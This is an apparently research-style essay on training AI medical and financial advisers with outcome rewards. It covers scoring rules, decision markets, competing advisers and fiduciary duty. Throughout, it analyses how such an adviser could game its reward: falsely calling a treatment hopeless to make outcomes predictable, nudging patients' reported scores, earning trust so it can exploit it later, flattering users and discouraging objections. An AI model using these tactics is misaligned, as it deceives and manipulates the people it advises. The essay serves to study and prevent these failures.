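Y is the expensive judgement, S is the cheap score, and X stands for other features of the case, such as the answer's length. The test used 4,961 prompts and five systems, and a stronger AI model supplied the expensive judgements. With these judgements for 5% of the answers, the method ranked pairs of systems correctly 99% of the time at a fourteenth of the cost. The check also caught a deliberately unhelpful system that the conversion overrated by 0.31. In the knee example, the expensive judgements would be results after six months.

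In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a similar idea to train a model to propose changes to the way other language models are built. They estimated that testing all 25,600 proposals in a typical training run would cost over $16 million, so they had a second model forecast how much each proposal would help and based the reward on its forecast. They periodically tested the proposals that the forecaster rated highest and gave it the results. On new tasks, the trained model's proposals brought larger gains than those of GPT-6-sol, a much stronger model. Without new results, the forecaster's rankings eventually became worse than random.

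A judge's ratings of advice could deteriorate in the same way. Messages that the judge overrates become more common during training, and a judge who never learns how the advice turned out has no reason to rate them differently. Checking the highest-rated advice against results would expose some of these mistakes. If the judge expected a score of 70 from an impressive exercise plan and patients ended at 55, the judge had overrated the plan.

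But Lin and colleagues had an advantage that an adviser's developer lacks, because a proposal's persuasive wording can't improve the result of an experiment. An adviser's message can influence both the patient's choice and the pain score. Suppose the judge at first forecasts 63 points for a pressing message, the same as for the plain description, but patients who receive the pressing message report 69. If the developer corrects the judge with these results, the judge will rate pressing messages higher, and the next round of training will favour them. Training would then be rewarding outcomes again, through the judge. The check on average error wouldn't reveal this, because the corrected forecasts are accurate.

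The developer can reduce the problem by limiting what the results may correct. Results from patients who never used the adviser can improve the judge's estimates of what surgery and physiotherapy do for people like A and B. The judge can then check the adviser's claims against those estimates. No result would change the judge's opinion of a way of writing, so pressure would gain nothing from the higher scores that follow it. (The clinic still sees only the result of the treatment each patient chose, which is a difficulty in its own right.)

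As with the disinterested predictor, the drawback is that the judge can't learn from results to value an explanation that keeps patients exercising for longer. The developer could tell the judge to value such an explanation if it works by making the purpose of the exercises clear, and leave the judge as it is if the explanation works by making patients feel guilty. But somebody would first have to find out why the explanation works, which can't be determined from a pain score.

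## Paying an adviser whose advice decides what is observed

A clinic that uses results to correct an adviser's forecasts sees only the result of the treatment each patient chose. If patients choose according to those forecasts, the adviser influences which forecasts the clinic can check. Most research on this problem is about paying human experts. For an AI adviser, the reward in training takes the place of payment.

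### Scoring one forecast

Squared error is a proper scoring rule, so an adviser that can't affect the answer does best by reporting the probability it believes. Suppose the question is whether a surgeon has a free slot this month. If the true chance is q and the adviser reports x, its expected loss is, as before,

(x − q)² + q(1 − q)

If q is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.21, while reporting 0.5 or 0.9 gives 0.25. Only the honest report gives the lowest average penalty, so the rule is strictly proper. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, note that a flat fee of $5 is proper too, since the adviser gains nothing by lying, but it gives no real incentive to be accurate.

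Even an honest adviser loses q(1 − q), which is 0.25 for an even chance and zero for a certainty. This loss does no harm if the adviser can't influence which question it has to answer, because it is then the same whatever the adviser reports.

### When the forecast picks the treatment

Suppose a patient with a damaged knee has a 0.5 chance of recovery after surgery and a 0.05 chance after physiotherapy. The patient will take whichever treatment the adviser forecasts has the higher chance of recovery, and the adviser's loss is the squared error of the forecast for that treatment.

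| Forecast for surgery | Forecast for physiotherapy | Patient takes | Adviser's expected loss | Chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | Surgery | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0 | 0.05 | Physiotherapy | 0.0475 | 5% |

Calling surgery hopeless cuts the adviser's expected loss by four-fifths. Nobody finds out that this forecast is false, because the patient never has the operation and the forecast for physiotherapy is perfectly accurate.

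The adviser gains from predictable results, whether they are good or bad. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives an example from intensive care, where some patients have a 90% chance of dying with ordinary care and a 20% chance with extra care. An honest forecast has an expected loss of 0.09 under ordinary care and 0.16 under extra care, so the adviser does better if the hospital withholds the extra care. It can cause this by forecasting that extra care would make death even more likely.

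Othman and Sandholm (2010), in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*, proved that other scoring rules have the same problem. If the user always takes the option with the best forecast, no rule can give the adviser a strict reason to be honest about every option, because the user never sees how the options not taken would have turned out. It would be enough for the user if the adviser were honest about the chosen option and that option really were the best, but no symmetric rule guarantees even this.

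A symmetric rule, such as squared error, treats success and failure alike, so an honest forecast earns the same on average for an option that succeeds 5% of the time as for one that succeeds 95% of the time. To always favour the better option, the rule would have to pay more at 50% than at 5%, and more still at 95%, which is impossible if 5% and 95% pay the same.

Paying the adviser only for improving on an earlier forecast doesn't solve the problem. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a company will invest in either solar or wind energy, depending on which seems more likely to make a profit. The current forecasts are a two-thirds chance of profit for solar and two-fifths for wind. An expert agrees about wind but believes that solar has only a one-third chance. If the expert reports this honestly, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast hasn't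 improved. If the expert corrects the solar forecast but also falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar and the expert expects to earn 2/9 for the correction.

### Occasional random choice

The patient could sometimes take the treatment with the worse forecast, so that either forecast might be tested. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, proved that a strictly proper scoring rule exists whenever the user has a nonzero chance of taking each option. One such rule divides the score for the chosen option by the probability of choosing it. The score for an option taken a tenth of the time is then multiplied by ten, so the adviser's average score is the same as if the user had tested every option.

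If the patient follows the better forecast nine times in ten, the adviser's expected losses are:

- honest: 0.9 × (0.25 / 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.0475 / 0.1) = 0.2975
- calling surgery hopeless: 0.1 × (0.5 / 0.1) + 0.9 × (0.0475 / 0.9) = 0.5475

The lie now lowers the adviser's score by 0.25. But the patient's chance of recovery falls from 50% to 45.5%, because one time in ten the patient takes physiotherapy despite an honest forecast. Reducing this to one time in a hundred would raise the chance to 49.55%, but the adviser's score for physiotherapy would then be multiplied by 100. An honest adviser would lose about 90 points whenever a patient took physiotherapy and recovered, which would happen to one patient in 2,000. Training on such rare and extreme scores would take a lot of data.

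Hudson adds that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad option at random, and may not know the exact probabilities of their choices. Random choice can also fail when several advisers are paid for improving on each other's forecasts. In one of Chen and Kash's examples, the correct forecasts for two options are 0.8 and 0.7, and the user picks each option with a probability proportional to its forecast. The next adviser does best by changing both to 0.75, which leaves the user with no useful information.

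### Cancelling a private interest

An adviser may also care which option the user takes for reasons unrelated to its score. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, imagines a mayor who asks a weather forecaster about rain before booking either the town park or a banquet hall for a ceremony. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback.

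Suppose the mayor books the hall if the forecast chance of rain is above 0.4, and the forecaster believes it is 0.3. Reporting 0.41 adds about 0.012 to the forecaster's expected squared error. If the kickback is worth 0.05 on the same scale, lying pays. Boutilier's compensation rule subtracts the forecaster's private benefit from the payment:

payment = proper score − private benefit from the decision taken

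The forecaster then loses 0.05 in payment whenever the mayor books the hall, which cancels the kickback, and the lie only costs 0.012.

The mayor has to know what the kickback is worth. If the mayor deducts only 0.02, the lie still gains the forecaster about 0.018. Boutilier proves that if the mayor knows each of the forecaster's benefits to within a range of width δ, the forecaster can gain at most 2δ by lying. The harm to the mayor can also be limited, because lying is most tempting near the threshold, where the choice of venue matters little to the mayor. But forecasters who expect to lose a kickback may refuse to forecast. To ensure they take part, the mayor may have to offer as much as the largest difference that any decision could make to them.

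An AI developer could deduct a known commission on surgery in this way. Subtler gains, such as users returning more often after hearing what they hoped to hear, would be harder to quantify. Compensation also doesn't solve the original problem, because the patient sees the result of only one treatment, while the mayor sees whether it rains no matter where the ceremony takes place.

### Scoring advisers against each other

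Hudson's solution lets the user always take the best option. Two advisers forecast the result of every option, and each receives the other's loss minus its own. With squared error, the first adviser's expected payment for the chosen option is

[(x₂ − q)² + q(1 − q)] − [(x₁ − q)² + q(1 − q)] = (x₂ − q)² − (x₁ − q)²

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two forecasts. The term q(1 − q), which made predictable options attractive, cancels out. If both advisers are honest, each expects a payment of zero whichever treatment the patient takes.

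Suppose the patient goes by the more favourable forecast for each treatment. If the first adviser calls surgery hopeless and the second honestly says 0.5, the patient has surgery and the first adviser expects to lose 0.25 to the second. If both call surgery hopeless, either one can gain 0.25 by switching to the honest forecast. Hudson proves that the user takes the best option in every equilibrium, meaning any set of forecasts where no adviser could gain by changing theirs alone. Among symmetric rules, only zero-sum rules of this kind can achieve that result.

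Hudson also trained small neural networks to advise a simulated user with eight possible actions. Without competition, the networks became more accurate about whichever action the user took but less accurate across all eight, because they influenced the user to choose predictable actions. The user's results levelled off early. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy and results both kept improving. Networks that had already learned to influence the user in this way did so less after zero-sum training.

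The theorems assume that all the advisers know the true probabilities. If one knows more than another, the incentive to steer can return. Suppose the second adviser is right about surgery but wrongly gives physiotherapy a 0.45 chance, and the patient averages the two forecasts. If the first adviser is honest, the patient has surgery, and the first adviser gets nothing because the second adviser's forecast for surgery is also right. If the first adviser instead reports 0 for surgery and 0.06 for physiotherapy, the averages are 0.25 and 0.255. The patient then chooses physiotherapy, and the first adviser expects to gain 0.16. In some of Hudson's experiments the forecasts differed slightly without leading to dishonesty, but Hudson leaves a theory of unequal knowledge to future work.

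### Giving the adviser a share

The impossibility result for symmetric rules leaves room for a rule that pays more for success than for failure. Othman and Sandholm found one that amounts to squared error plus a bonus of 1 for success. An honest adviser then expects

q − q(1 − q) = q²

This is 0.25 for surgery and 0.0025 for physiotherapy, so the adviser now prefers the treatment that is better for the patient. A smaller bonus would not always be enough. With a bonus of 0.5, the adviser would expect 0 from an option that never works and −0.06 from one that works 20% of the time, so it would prefer the option that never works.

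Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, show that every rule of this kind amounts to giving or selling the adviser shares in the user's result. An adviser who owns shares wants the user to do well and so recommends the best option. If each further share costs a little more than the last, the adviser keeps buying until the price reaches what it expects a share to be worth, which reveals how well it expects the user to do. The adviser must not hold shares that pay out when the user does badly.

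Paying the adviser a share of the outcome makes the recommendation honest, but the user learns little else. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such a payment can strictly reward honesty about the recommended option's expected value, but not about any other feature of its possible results. In an earlier example, surgery left 80% of patients with a score of 80 and the rest with 30, for an average of 70. The adviser has no strict incentive to reveal that one patient in five ends up at 30, although a cautious patient would want to know. Rewarding accuracy about this risk as well would make the adviser favour predictable treatments again.

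The adviser's share must also depend on what the user really values. Hudson objects that these values are often hard to specify, and that the method can fail if the outcome changes them or the user's ability to report them. A share in the pain score is an outcome reward that gives the adviser a stake, so the adviser would again gain by pressing patient A into an operation and by hinting that patients should score high. Oesterheld and Conitzer's proofs don't cover such cases, because in their model the adviser affects the result only by recommending an option.

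### Keeping advice out of the answer key

Under Della Penna's settlement factorization, the advice may influence the decision in any way, but the adviser must not be able to influence the label, which is the recorded result that determines its payment.

Della Penna's main example is a company that asks several providers for plans to move a computer system. A single language model could read the plans, choose a provider, judge whether the work succeeded and set the payment, but a persuasive plan might then influence how the model judges the work. A factorized version first turns each plan into a standard record of claims and evidence. The company uses all the records to choose a provider, but bases payment on hidden tests or later audits that the provider's text can't affect. Separate prompts for choosing and evaluating aren't enough if the evaluator still reads the provider's text.

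In practice some influence usually remains. Della Penna proves that honest advice is still the adviser's best policy if

γ > D + 2Lε

The honest-advice margin, γ, is the least that an adviser would lose in expected payment by being dishonest if its advice could not affect the label. D is the most it could gain outside the payment, such as through a commission, by changing the decision. L is the difference between the highest and lowest possible payments. The leakage, ε, compares the label actually used with one that the advice can't affect. It is the largest difference between the two in the probability of any result being recorded, with the decision held fixed. The factor of 2 arises because an imperfect label can underpay honest advice by Lε and overpay dishonest advice by the same amount.

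Suppose γ is 0.3, D is 0.1 and L is 1. With a leakage of 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.1 + 2 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.2, which is below γ, so honesty is the best policy. With a leakage of 0.12, it is 0.34, which is above γ, so honesty is no longer guaranteed to be best. The adviser might still be honest, but in some cases with these numbers, lying earns it more. The limit is a leakage of 0.1, so reducing leakage from 0.12 to 0.11 would not restore the guarantee.

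Higher pay can help, because it multiplies γ and L but leaves D unchanged. At a leakage of 0.12, the condition holds again once the developer multiplies the payment by more than 0.1 / (0.3 − 0.24), or about 1.67. At 0.16, no increase is enough, because 2Lε is larger than γ and higher pay multiplies both equally. The developer could instead use a clean label in some randomly chosen cases. At a leakage of 0.12, more than one case in six would need one, and the adviser must not be able to predict or influence which cases get one.

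A statistical test can prove that the advice affects the label, but Della Penna argues that no feasible sample can prove that this leakage is small when many different labels are possible. The evaluator's design has to guarantee that, for example by adding enough random noise that no change in the advice can change any label's probability by more than a set factor. Keeping leakage within 0.1 would require a factor of about 1.11. The noise also reduces the margin for honesty.

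The margin γ may be much smaller than 0.3, because it has to cover small lies too. Under squared error, a forecast that is off by 0.1 lowers the score by only 0.01. If advisers report in steps of 0.1, γ is at most 0.01, so the leakage has to stay below 0.005 even without outside interests. A larger margin is possible if several advisers answer yes or no and each receives 1 for agreeing with the majority of the others. With 11 advisers who are each independently right 70% of the time, Della Penna's formula gives a margin of about 0.32. But copies of one language model are not independent and could all make the same mistake.

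Factorization only protects a margin that some other rule has created. Under plain squared error, the adviser in the knee example gains 0.2025 by calling surgery hopeless, so the condition fails even with no leakage. The developer would still need random choice, competing advisers or a share in the result to create the margin.

### One person and one decision

These theorems, like the earlier analysis of incentives, assume an adviser that maximises its expected payment. A trained language model may not do so.

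The user fits the theory even less well. The theory requires a random choice with a known probability for each option, but people deciding about an operation talk to relatives, forget many of the numbers and don't follow a fixed rule. They also decide only once, so they can't make up for a bad choice as a company with hundreds of similar decisions can. A service could randomise across its patients, but one in ten would then receive a treatment with a 5% chance of success so that the adviser stays honest with the rest.

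Scoring rules also need a fixed list of options. Hudson mentions a diner who asks for forecasts about nearby restaurants without saying what they would order. If the adviser predicts that the diner won't enjoy a restaurant, the diner may order something cheap there, which helps the prediction come true. When someone asks about a knee, the adviser may help most by suggesting an option that wasn't on the list.

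Competition between advisers would require at least two with the same knowledge. Two copies of one model nearly meet this requirement, but if both falsely advise that surgery is hopeless, each one's expected payment is zero, the same as if both had been honest. The lie fails only if one copy contradicts the other, and training may not produce a copy that does.

The label is the hardest part to protect, because the person who reads the advice also reports the result. In the earlier example, a hint to score high added 8 points on a 100-point scale without changing treatment or recovery. If payment is proportional to the score, the leakage is at least 0.08. The margin for honest advice would then have to exceed 0.16, or 16 points on the pain scale, even if the adviser had no outside interest. That is more than the average difference between surgery and physiotherapy, which was 10 points.

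A developer can avoid some of these problems with a label that doesn't depend on this user's choice or report. The clinic could score both forecasts against the recoveries of similar patients who never used the adviser. If those patients have the same chances of recovery as the user, the expected loss is 0.2975 for an honest adviser and 0.5475 for one that calls surgery hopeless. These are the same losses as with random choice, but nobody has to take the worse treatment. This method scores only numerical forecasts, so it doesn't discourage pressure in the rest of the message. It also requires enough similar patients, and there may be none for a builder with an unusual injury.

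## Trust and deference as a route to reward

Most of these payment rules assume that the user acts on the adviser's forecasts. Real patients often ignore advice, and ignored advice can't improve their results. An adviser rewarded on outcomes therefore gains from being trusted as well as from being right.

### What compliance is worth

Suppose a recommendation raises the reward by g if the user follows it and by nothing if they don't. If c is the chance that they follow it, then

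expected gain = c × g

Suppose each of the adviser's next 20 recommendations would bring 5 points to a user who followed it. If the user follows 40% of them, the adviser's expected reward is 0.4 × 5 × 20 = 40 points. If the user follows 80%, it is 80. Making one recommendation a point better would add only 0.4 points at the lower rate. A first message that doubled compliance would therefore increase the adviser's total expected reward even if it lost the adviser 39 points in that conversation.

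Trust also multiplies the effect of bad advice. Compared with physiotherapy, surgery adds 10 points to patient A's score but is 5 points worse by A's own valuation. If A would otherwise choose physiotherapy, recommending surgery at a compliance of 0.4 gains the adviser 4 points and leaves A 2 points worse off. At a compliance of 0.8, the adviser gains 8 points and A is 4 points worse off.

Training can reinforce building trust for later use only if it credits early messages with later rewards, which MONA does not do. Scoring each conversation separately wouldn't remove the incentive entirely, because an adviser can win trust and use it within one conversation.

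The trial by Luettgau and colleagues randomly varied three features of the chatbot: whether its instructions stressed safety, whether its advice was concrete or general, and whether it had personal information about the participant. Only the personal information reliably changed the share of people who said they had followed the advice, raising it from 73.6% to 77.7%. By the formula, this raises the return on each recommendation by about 6%. A doubling would be impossible because about three-quarters of users already comply. But the information came from a few questionnaires, and the researchers think the effect could be larger for chatbots that remember hundreds of conversations. Some of the extra compliance may also have been justified, because well-being at follow-up was slightly higher with personal information.

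### Good advice as an investment

An adviser can give good advice now in order to benefit from bad advice later. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a user who doesn't know an adviser's motives. The adviser is either a friend, who wants what the user wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The user consults the adviser repeatedly, on questions of varying importance. The adviser knows the right answer to each question, and the user learns it only after deciding. An enemy can make the same promises as a friend, so the user can judge the adviser only by its record. If an enemy lies, the user recognises it as an enemy and ignores its advice from then on.

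Suppose a user faces two questions, worth 1 and 10, and wins a question's value by deciding correctly or loses it by deciding wrongly. An enemy adviser wins whatever the user loses and loses whatever the user wins. If the user trusts the enemy and it lies about the first question, it wins 1, but the user won't trust it on the second. If it tells the truth first, it loses 1 and then wins 10 by lying, for a total of 9. If the question worth 10 comes first, the enemy lies at once, since by telling the truth it would lose 10 for the chance to win 1.

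More generally, let x be the importance of the present question and V the value to the enemy of keeping its credit. Honesty brings −x + V and a lie brings x, so the enemy lies if

x > V / 2

If enemies always tell the truth about the small question, the user learns nothing from good advice on it. A user who initially thought the adviser was 60% likely to be a friend still thinks so, follows it on the large question, and expects to gain 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. A user who started at 40% would not follow it. In equilibrium, an enemy facing this second user lies about the small question a third of the time. An adviser that tells the truth about the small question is then a friend with probability 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3) = 0.5, which is just enough for the user to consider following it.

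The user can limit the damage by raising the stakes slowly. If the questions are worth 1, 2, 4 and 8, an enemy that is honest three times loses 7 and then wins 8. Its net gain of 1 is what it would have won by lying at the start, so it gains nothing by waiting. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, found a similar pattern in a model where the person receiving the advice may have the hidden bias. When the possible conflict of interest is large, the stakes start small and grow at a rate that leaves the biased party indifferent between acting on the bias now and waiting. The larger the possible conflict, the smaller the first stakes and the faster they grow. People can rarely arrange their questions this way, and the first thing someone asks a medical adviser may be whether to have an operation.

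An adviser trained on pain scores has interests that match the patient's on most questions and diverge where the score leaves something out. It can therefore earn trust more easily than the enemy in Sobel's model, which has to act against its own interests by helping the user. The knee adviser is rewarded for good advice about exercises and sleep, and the same advice earns the patient's trust. When it later recommends surgery to patient A, its good record is real, but that record doesn't show whether it takes the small child into account.

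The knee adviser is also harder to expose. Patient A's knee may well improve after surgery, and A may never learn that physiotherapy would have been better. If users discover only one misleading message in ten, misleading the user brings x + 0.9V on average, and the threshold falls from V/2 to V/20. People also do not seem to become more cautious as the stakes rise. Luettgau and colleagues found no reliable difference in how often participants followed low-stakes and high-stakes advice.

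### Four ways to gain trust

An adviser can gain trust by being right and showing it. For example, it might predict that a patient's knee will be stiffest in the second week of exercises and explain why, and the patient can then see that it was right. It can also gain trust by flattering the patient and agreeing with them, encouraging emotional attachment, or undermining their confidence in their own judgement or in other sources. An outcome reward treats these methods differently only where they lead to different scores.

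| Way of gaining trust | Why the user complies more | When it lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Being right and showing it | Earlier advice worked | Rarely |
| Flattery and agreement | The adviser seems to understand and approve of them | When the adviser agrees to something that harms the knee |
| Emotional attachment | They don't want to disappoint the adviser | When the attachment crowds out treatment |
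| Undermining other judgement | They hear or heed fewer objections | When an objection would have led to a higher score |

With equally good recommendations, an adviser earns the same reward whether its good record or its flattery raises compliance from 0.4 to 0.8. Rewarding outcomes does discourage some flattery that rewarding immediate ratings would encourage. For example, an adviser that agrees with a patient who calls the exercises pointless will probably score lower on pain relief. But it can be strict about the exercises and still agree with everything the patient says about a quarrel with their sister, because the reward doesn't depend on how the quarrel turns out.

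Undermining other sources works similarly. Discouraging patient B from seeing a physiotherapist who would have persuaded them to have surgery lowers the score, but discouraging patient A from seeing one who would have reminded them of the six weeks without lifting raises it. The adviser is therefore rewarded for keeping users from hearing exactly the objections based on something the score omits.

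### Agreement and its effects

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how an AI's agreement affects people who ask it about quarrels. They first compared 11 language models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often. On posts to a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

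In two of their experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in such a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In a third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up to do one or the other. After eight rounds with the agreeing chatbot, participants rated themselves about 25% more in the right than those who had talked to the critical one, and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Participants in the imagined disputes also wrote to the other person. About half of those who had read an agreeing reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had read a critical one.

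People nevertheless preferred the agreeing replies, rating their quality 9–15% higher. In the experiments that compared reply styles or used live chat, trust was also 6–9% higher and willingness to return 13% higher. If compliance rose in proportion to trust, a starting rate of 0.4 would rise to about 0.43. But the experiments didn't measure compliance, and the "dependence" in the title is an intention to return, recorded straight after one exchange. The experiments also had no neutral reply for comparison, so part of the difference may come from people disliking criticism.

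In one experiment, researchers told some participants that a person had written replies about a dispute, and told others that an AI had. The second group trusted the supposed writer less, but the replies changed their judgement of the dispute just as much. A developer therefore can't assume that users who report little trust in an adviser are safe from its influence.

### Reliance in real conversations

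*Who's in Charge?*, a study by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, used AI models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, and for ones in which the user left moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. Severe cases of each occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health and wellness, but under 1% of those about software.

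The researchers also recorded how far users treated Claude as an authority, felt attached to it or depended on it. Some users asked whether to shower or eat first. Among conversations with at least moderate potential for harm, signs that the harm had happened were more common when users saw Claude as an authority or were attached to it. These are correlations, and people in distress may be more likely both to become attached and to come to harm. The transcripts also rarely show what users did afterwards, so most of the figures describe potential harm.

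User ratings came from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average when users had acted on Claude's words against their own values, often with signs of regret. It stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief, presumably because they hadn't noticed it was false. Asking users for a later rating would probably reveal much of the harm from actions they took against their values, but miss much of the harm from false beliefs.

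Selecting replies with Anthropic's preference model, which was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, did not change the share of disempowering replies much. To test this, the researchers had a Claude model generate 3,600 test conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw disempowering replies. The preference model then chose among up to 32 replies to each.

Attachment is easier to study when researchers can control it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports trials in which researchers set a chatbot to one of five levels of relationship-seeking behaviour. Some versions could remember earlier conversations. In one trial, participants had a single session and answered further questions five weeks later, after a month without contact. A developer could use a similar design and also record which advice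 people followed, to estimate how much compliance the attachment produces.

### When deference is justified

Deference means following advice because of who gave it, without weighing the reasons oneself. It can be sensible, as it usually is when a patient takes a pharmacist's word that two drugs shouldn't be combined. *Who's in Charge?* treats deference as harmful only if it leads to false beliefs, to value judgements that aren't the user's own, or to actions that conflict with the user's values.

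In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of when deference is justified. On his view, people normally have reason to accept an authority if they are more likely to do what their own reasons support by following it than by judging for themselves. The authority should base its directives on the reasons that already apply to those people. Its directives then replace their own weighing of those reasons, rather than adding one more reason to weigh. Someone who follows a better judge only when they already agree with it decides no better than they would alone.

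Some evidence suggests that an AI adviser could pass this test on financial advice. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* describes research which found that following AI advice would bring people closer to the saving, spending and investing that standard economic models recommend. Stanford's business school reports from the same research that most simulated users over 30 built up meaningful savings, and many retired with more than $1 million. Around 40% of the real people who had written the prompts had less than $10,000 in savings. The advice was weaker on adjusting to a loss of income and on spending savings in retirement. These results come from simulations, and economic models only approximate each saver's own reasons. Somebody who would rather support a parent now than retire rich may have good reason to depart from the models' recommendations.

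Both patients see the same knee adviser with the same record, but it passes Raz's test only for patient B. Its recommendation is based on pain, and patient A also cares about being able to lift a child. If A lets the recommendation replace all of these reasons, A will decide without considering the child. A can instead defer in part, by accepting the adviser's estimate of how each treatment affects pain and deciding alone how much six weeks without lifting matter. To do this, A has to know what the adviser took into account.

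Raz later added that making some decisions oneself is more important than making them correctly. Whom to marry is a plausible example, and the lawyer's choice between law and nursing may be another. In such cases, even an adviser's excellent record is not a sufficient reason for the user to hand over the choice.

An adviser's reliability doesn't depend on how the user came to trust it. Flattery may lead someone to defer to an adviser that deserves their trust, and they may benefit. But they will go on deferring even if a later version is worse, because their trust never depended on the quality of the advice. Developers who invite such reliance may owe users something in return, and Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that inviting it helps make developers fiduciaries.

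### Measuring appropriate reliance

A compliance rate can't show whether people follow advice when they should. To find out, a researcher can ask users for their own choice first, then show them the advice and record their final choice. Two rates matter:

- a = the share of users who switch to the advice when they were wrong and the adviser was right
- s = the share who keep their own choice when they were right and the adviser was wrong

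Suppose there are two options, the user alone is right 60% of the time, the adviser is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 100 decisions, both are right in 48, only the adviser in 32, only the user in 12, and neither in 8. If users keep their choice whenever the adviser agrees with it, then

correct decisions = 48 + 32a + 12s

| How the user handles disagreement | a | s | Correct out of 100 |
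|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows the advice | 0 | 1 | 60 |
| Follows it 74% of the time, whoever is right | 0.74 | 0.26 | 75 |
| Always follows it | 1 | 0 | 80 |
| Follows it mostly when it is right | 0.9 | 0.7 | 85 |

The users in the second and fourth rows follow the advice equally often when they disagree with it, about 74% of the time, but one group makes ten more correct decisions per hundred. The 75.6% compliance in the British trial could come from users like either group. In the experiment that *Tailored to you* cites, people seldom adopted badly justified moral advice. This suggests that people are somewhat selective about which advice they follow, but advice can be right or wrong however well it is justified.

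The formula also gives a rough version of Raz's test. Always deferring is better than judging each case if

32 × (1 − a) > 12 × s

The left side counts the good recommendations the user would reject, and the right side counts the bad ones they would catch. The discriminating user rejects about three good recommendations and catches about eight bad ones, so they would make about five fewer correct decisions if they always deferred. The user in the second row would make five more.

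An outcome reward that matched the user's own reasons would therefore encourage deference in users who judge advice poorly and discourage it in users who judge advice well. The pain score doesn't match those reasons, so the adviser loses reward when patient A rightly refuses surgery, even though A's choice counts towards s. Researchers who measure a and s have to judge what was right by the patient's own priorities and by what could be known at the time, or they will record A's good judgement as a mistake.

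Bad advice about a real operation could injure someone, so researchers would mostly have to use invented cases or correct the advice before anyone acts on it. Where possible, the bad advice should come from the adviser's own mistakes, because users may spot a crude planted error more easily than a mistake the adviser argues for well.

Repeating the test after some months would show what kind of trust had grown. If a has risen and s has held steady, users have become more willing to accept good advice and no less resistant to bad advice. If a has risen and s has fallen, they may only have become more obedient. Researchers also need to test large decisions separately, because an adviser like Sobel's enemy may give good advice on small decisions to earn trust that it can exploit on a large one.

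## Fiduciary duty and informed consent for an adviser with a stake

A patient who relies on a doctor can't check most of what the doctor says, so the law makes the doctor a fiduciary. A fiduciary has undertaken to act in another person's interest, and courts can hold them to duties of loyalty and care. Lawyers, trustees and many investment advisers are fiduciaries too. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) gives the usual reason, which is that these experts know things their clients don't and could exploit that. The developer of an AI adviser is in a similar position, and if outcomes determine the adviser's training or the developer's income, the developer may also have a stake in what the user decides.

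### When someone becomes a fiduciary

Some people become fiduciaries by taking on a recognised role, such as trustee or agent. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) cites the standard American definition of agency, under which one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other agrees to do so.

Others become fiduciaries because of how a relationship develops. Lange argues that these include developers of long-used AI assistants. The developer must have power over the user's important interests and must have undertaken, openly or by implication, to act in the user's interest, and the user must reasonably rely on that undertaking. Power alone isn't enough, since employers have it over their employees but are not their fiduciaries. Lange finds the undertaking in the product's design. An assistant that is always attentive and expresses concern for the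 user encourages users to rely on it, and terms of service disclaiming the undertaking don't necessarily cancel it.

The undertaking is stronger if the developer built the assistant for sensitive advice, if the assistant encourages users to disclose a lot about themselves, and if it is meant for long use. Lange thinks even a general-purpose assistant meets all three conditions once somebody has used it for months and given it personal information. The knee adviser, which talks to a patient every week for half a year, would meet them easily. The duties fall on whoever has the relevant control. If one company trains the adviser and a clinic monitors it, the company owes loyalty in choosing the reward and the clinic owes care in looking for harm. Lange leaves open what happens when people run a model on their own computers.

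### Loyalty, care, good faith and candour

Lange uses a common list of four duties. The examples in the last column apply them to the knee adviser.

| Duty | What it requires | A possible breach |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Not putting one's own interests before the user's | Training the adviser to favour operations that earn the developer a fee |
| Care | Competent and informed judgement, which includes looking for problems | Never checking how patients with small children fare after surgery |
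| Good faith | Using one's authority only for purposes the user could reasonably expect | Retraining the adviser to discourage surgery because the developer dislikes it on principle |
| Candour | Telling users what they need to know to protect their interests | Concealing that pain scores train the adviser |

A developer can breach its duties of loyalty and care even when the breach itself causes no harm. In Lange's example, a trustee invests the trust's money in a venture she personally profits from. She has breached her duty of loyalty even if the venture succeeds, because the beneficiary was entitled to a judgement free of that interest. Similarly, a developer that could have detected a pattern of harm but didn't look has breached its duty of care, even if nobody could have prevented the harm.

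Good faith is the most demanding of the four for an adviser that keeps learning. Lange imagines a developer who decides that users would be better off with an assistant that contradicts them more often. The developer announces and explains the change, and expects to lose money by it. Lange still considers it a breach because users never authorised the developer to act on its own view of what is good for them, though he allows changes that the law or safety requires. Training on outcomes changes the adviser after every round. Often nobody chose the change or could say what purpose it serves, so the developer would have trouble showing that the purpose was proper.

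### Eliminate, neutralise or cease

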